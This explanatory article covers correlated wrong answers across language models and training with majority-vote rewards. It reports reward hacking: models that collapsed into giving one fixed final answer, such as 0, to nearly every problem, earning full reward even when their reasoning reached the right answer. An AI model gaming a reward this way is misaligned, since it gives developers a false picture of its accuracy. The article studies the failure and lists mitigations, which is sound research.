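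*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports a smaller, exploratory comparison in which GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance. The pattern was clear for the smaller models from each company, but not for the largest pair.

Random guessing is a weak baseline for shared errors because some wrong options are tempting to almost everyone. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a better one. For each pair of models, it calculates how often both give the same wrong answer, as a share of the questions that at least one gets wrong. It then estimates the share expected by chance, using how often other models' wrong answers to the same question match. For example, if two models each err independently on 20% of questions, at least one errs on 36% and both err on 4%. If wrong answers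 from other models match 60% of the time, the expected share is 4/36 × 0.6, or about 6.7%. A much higher share would mean that popular wrong options alone don't explain the matching errors. The two models might still have unrelated weaknesses that affect the same hard questions.

Suppose a consistency check has let through 9,300 answers, of which 300 are wrong. A second model answers the same questions and disagrees with 5% of the 9,000 right answers, causing 450 false alarms. If it repeats 10% of the 300 errors, it exposes the other 270, and 38% of its alarms are correct. If it repeats 70%, it exposes only 90, and 17% of its alarms are correct. A labelled sample can show which case is closer before anyone pays for the second model.

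Taking a vote among many models doesn't solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Without labels, no one would have known which model was best, so voting could still be better than picking one at random.

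### Training a model to be consistent

Developers can also use consistency as a training signal. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The reward usually comes from comparing answers with labels, but developers can instead treat the model's most common answer to a question as correct and reward every answer that matches it.

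Training a model to give its most common answer works as long as that answer is usually right. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on each of 700 questions, and 30% of the time on each of another 300, where it gives one particular wrong answer more often than the right one. Its accuracy is 51%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, its accuracy rises to 70%. But it now gives the same wrong answer every time on the other 300 questions, so repeating them would no longer expose the errors.

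Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tried this on mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-Math 7B, using the majority answer out of 32 as the label. At its best, the trained model was about twice as accurate as the original on competition problems it had not trained on. With two of the three training sets, it did about as well as a model trained on the correct answers. On the third and hardest set, DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model had started writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

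That strategy earns the highest possible reward. If every attempt at every problem ends with the same answer, every attempt matches the majority.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 3B on science questions with the same kind of reward. By step 846, the model gave 0 as its final answer to a question about how much sugar to put in a solution and to another about the maximum speed of a wheel, even though its written reasoning had reached the correct answers, 68.4 grams and a formula for the speed. Both responses received full reward.

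Accuracy can also stop improving without such an obvious collapse. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on 30 competition problems. Agreement among its answers rose much faster with majority-vote rewards than with correct labels, and accuracy levelled off soon after agreement reached its maximum. Accuracy rose from 7.5% before training to a final 22% with voting and 63% with labels.

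These papers report several ways to prevent or delay the collapse:

- **Stopping early.** Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, and used their labels to find the point where accuracy peaked. Accuracy on other tests peaked at nearly the same point.
- **Fixing the labels in advance.** They also recorded the original model's majority answers and trained on those instead of updating them. Answering 0 to everything then earns a reward only when the recorded answer is 0. Training stayed stable and accuracy was about as good, but any wrong majority answers remained in the labels.
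- **Starting with easier problems.** Training on the third of DAPO where the original model's answers agreed most often delayed the collapse through three passes over the data. Choosing those problems took no labels.
- **Reducing the weight of questions with few distinct answers.** Yang, Xia and colleagues' method does this when the number of distinct answers is at most 10% of the number of attempts. Combined with a better way of estimating labels, it raised the model's average score on three tests from 51.6 to 53.3. Training with correct labels gave 78.7.
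- **Teaching the model to reason first.** Rahman and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on worked solutions that included the full reasoning. Majority-vote training then improved it, especially if it had also read a large amount of mathematical text beforehand. Training on solutions without the reasoning didn't produce this improvement.

In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) review many training methods that use little or no human feedback. They warn that as rewards rely less on independent evidence, they become easier to exploit and more vulnerable to shared errors.

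The model that answered 0 would have failed other simple checks. A program could have counted how often unrelated questions received the same answer, or compared each final answer with the reasoning before it. But developers who added those checks to the reward would be training the model to pass them too, perhaps without making it more accurate. They could instead keep some checks and a labelled sample out of the training process, and use them only to decide when to stop training.
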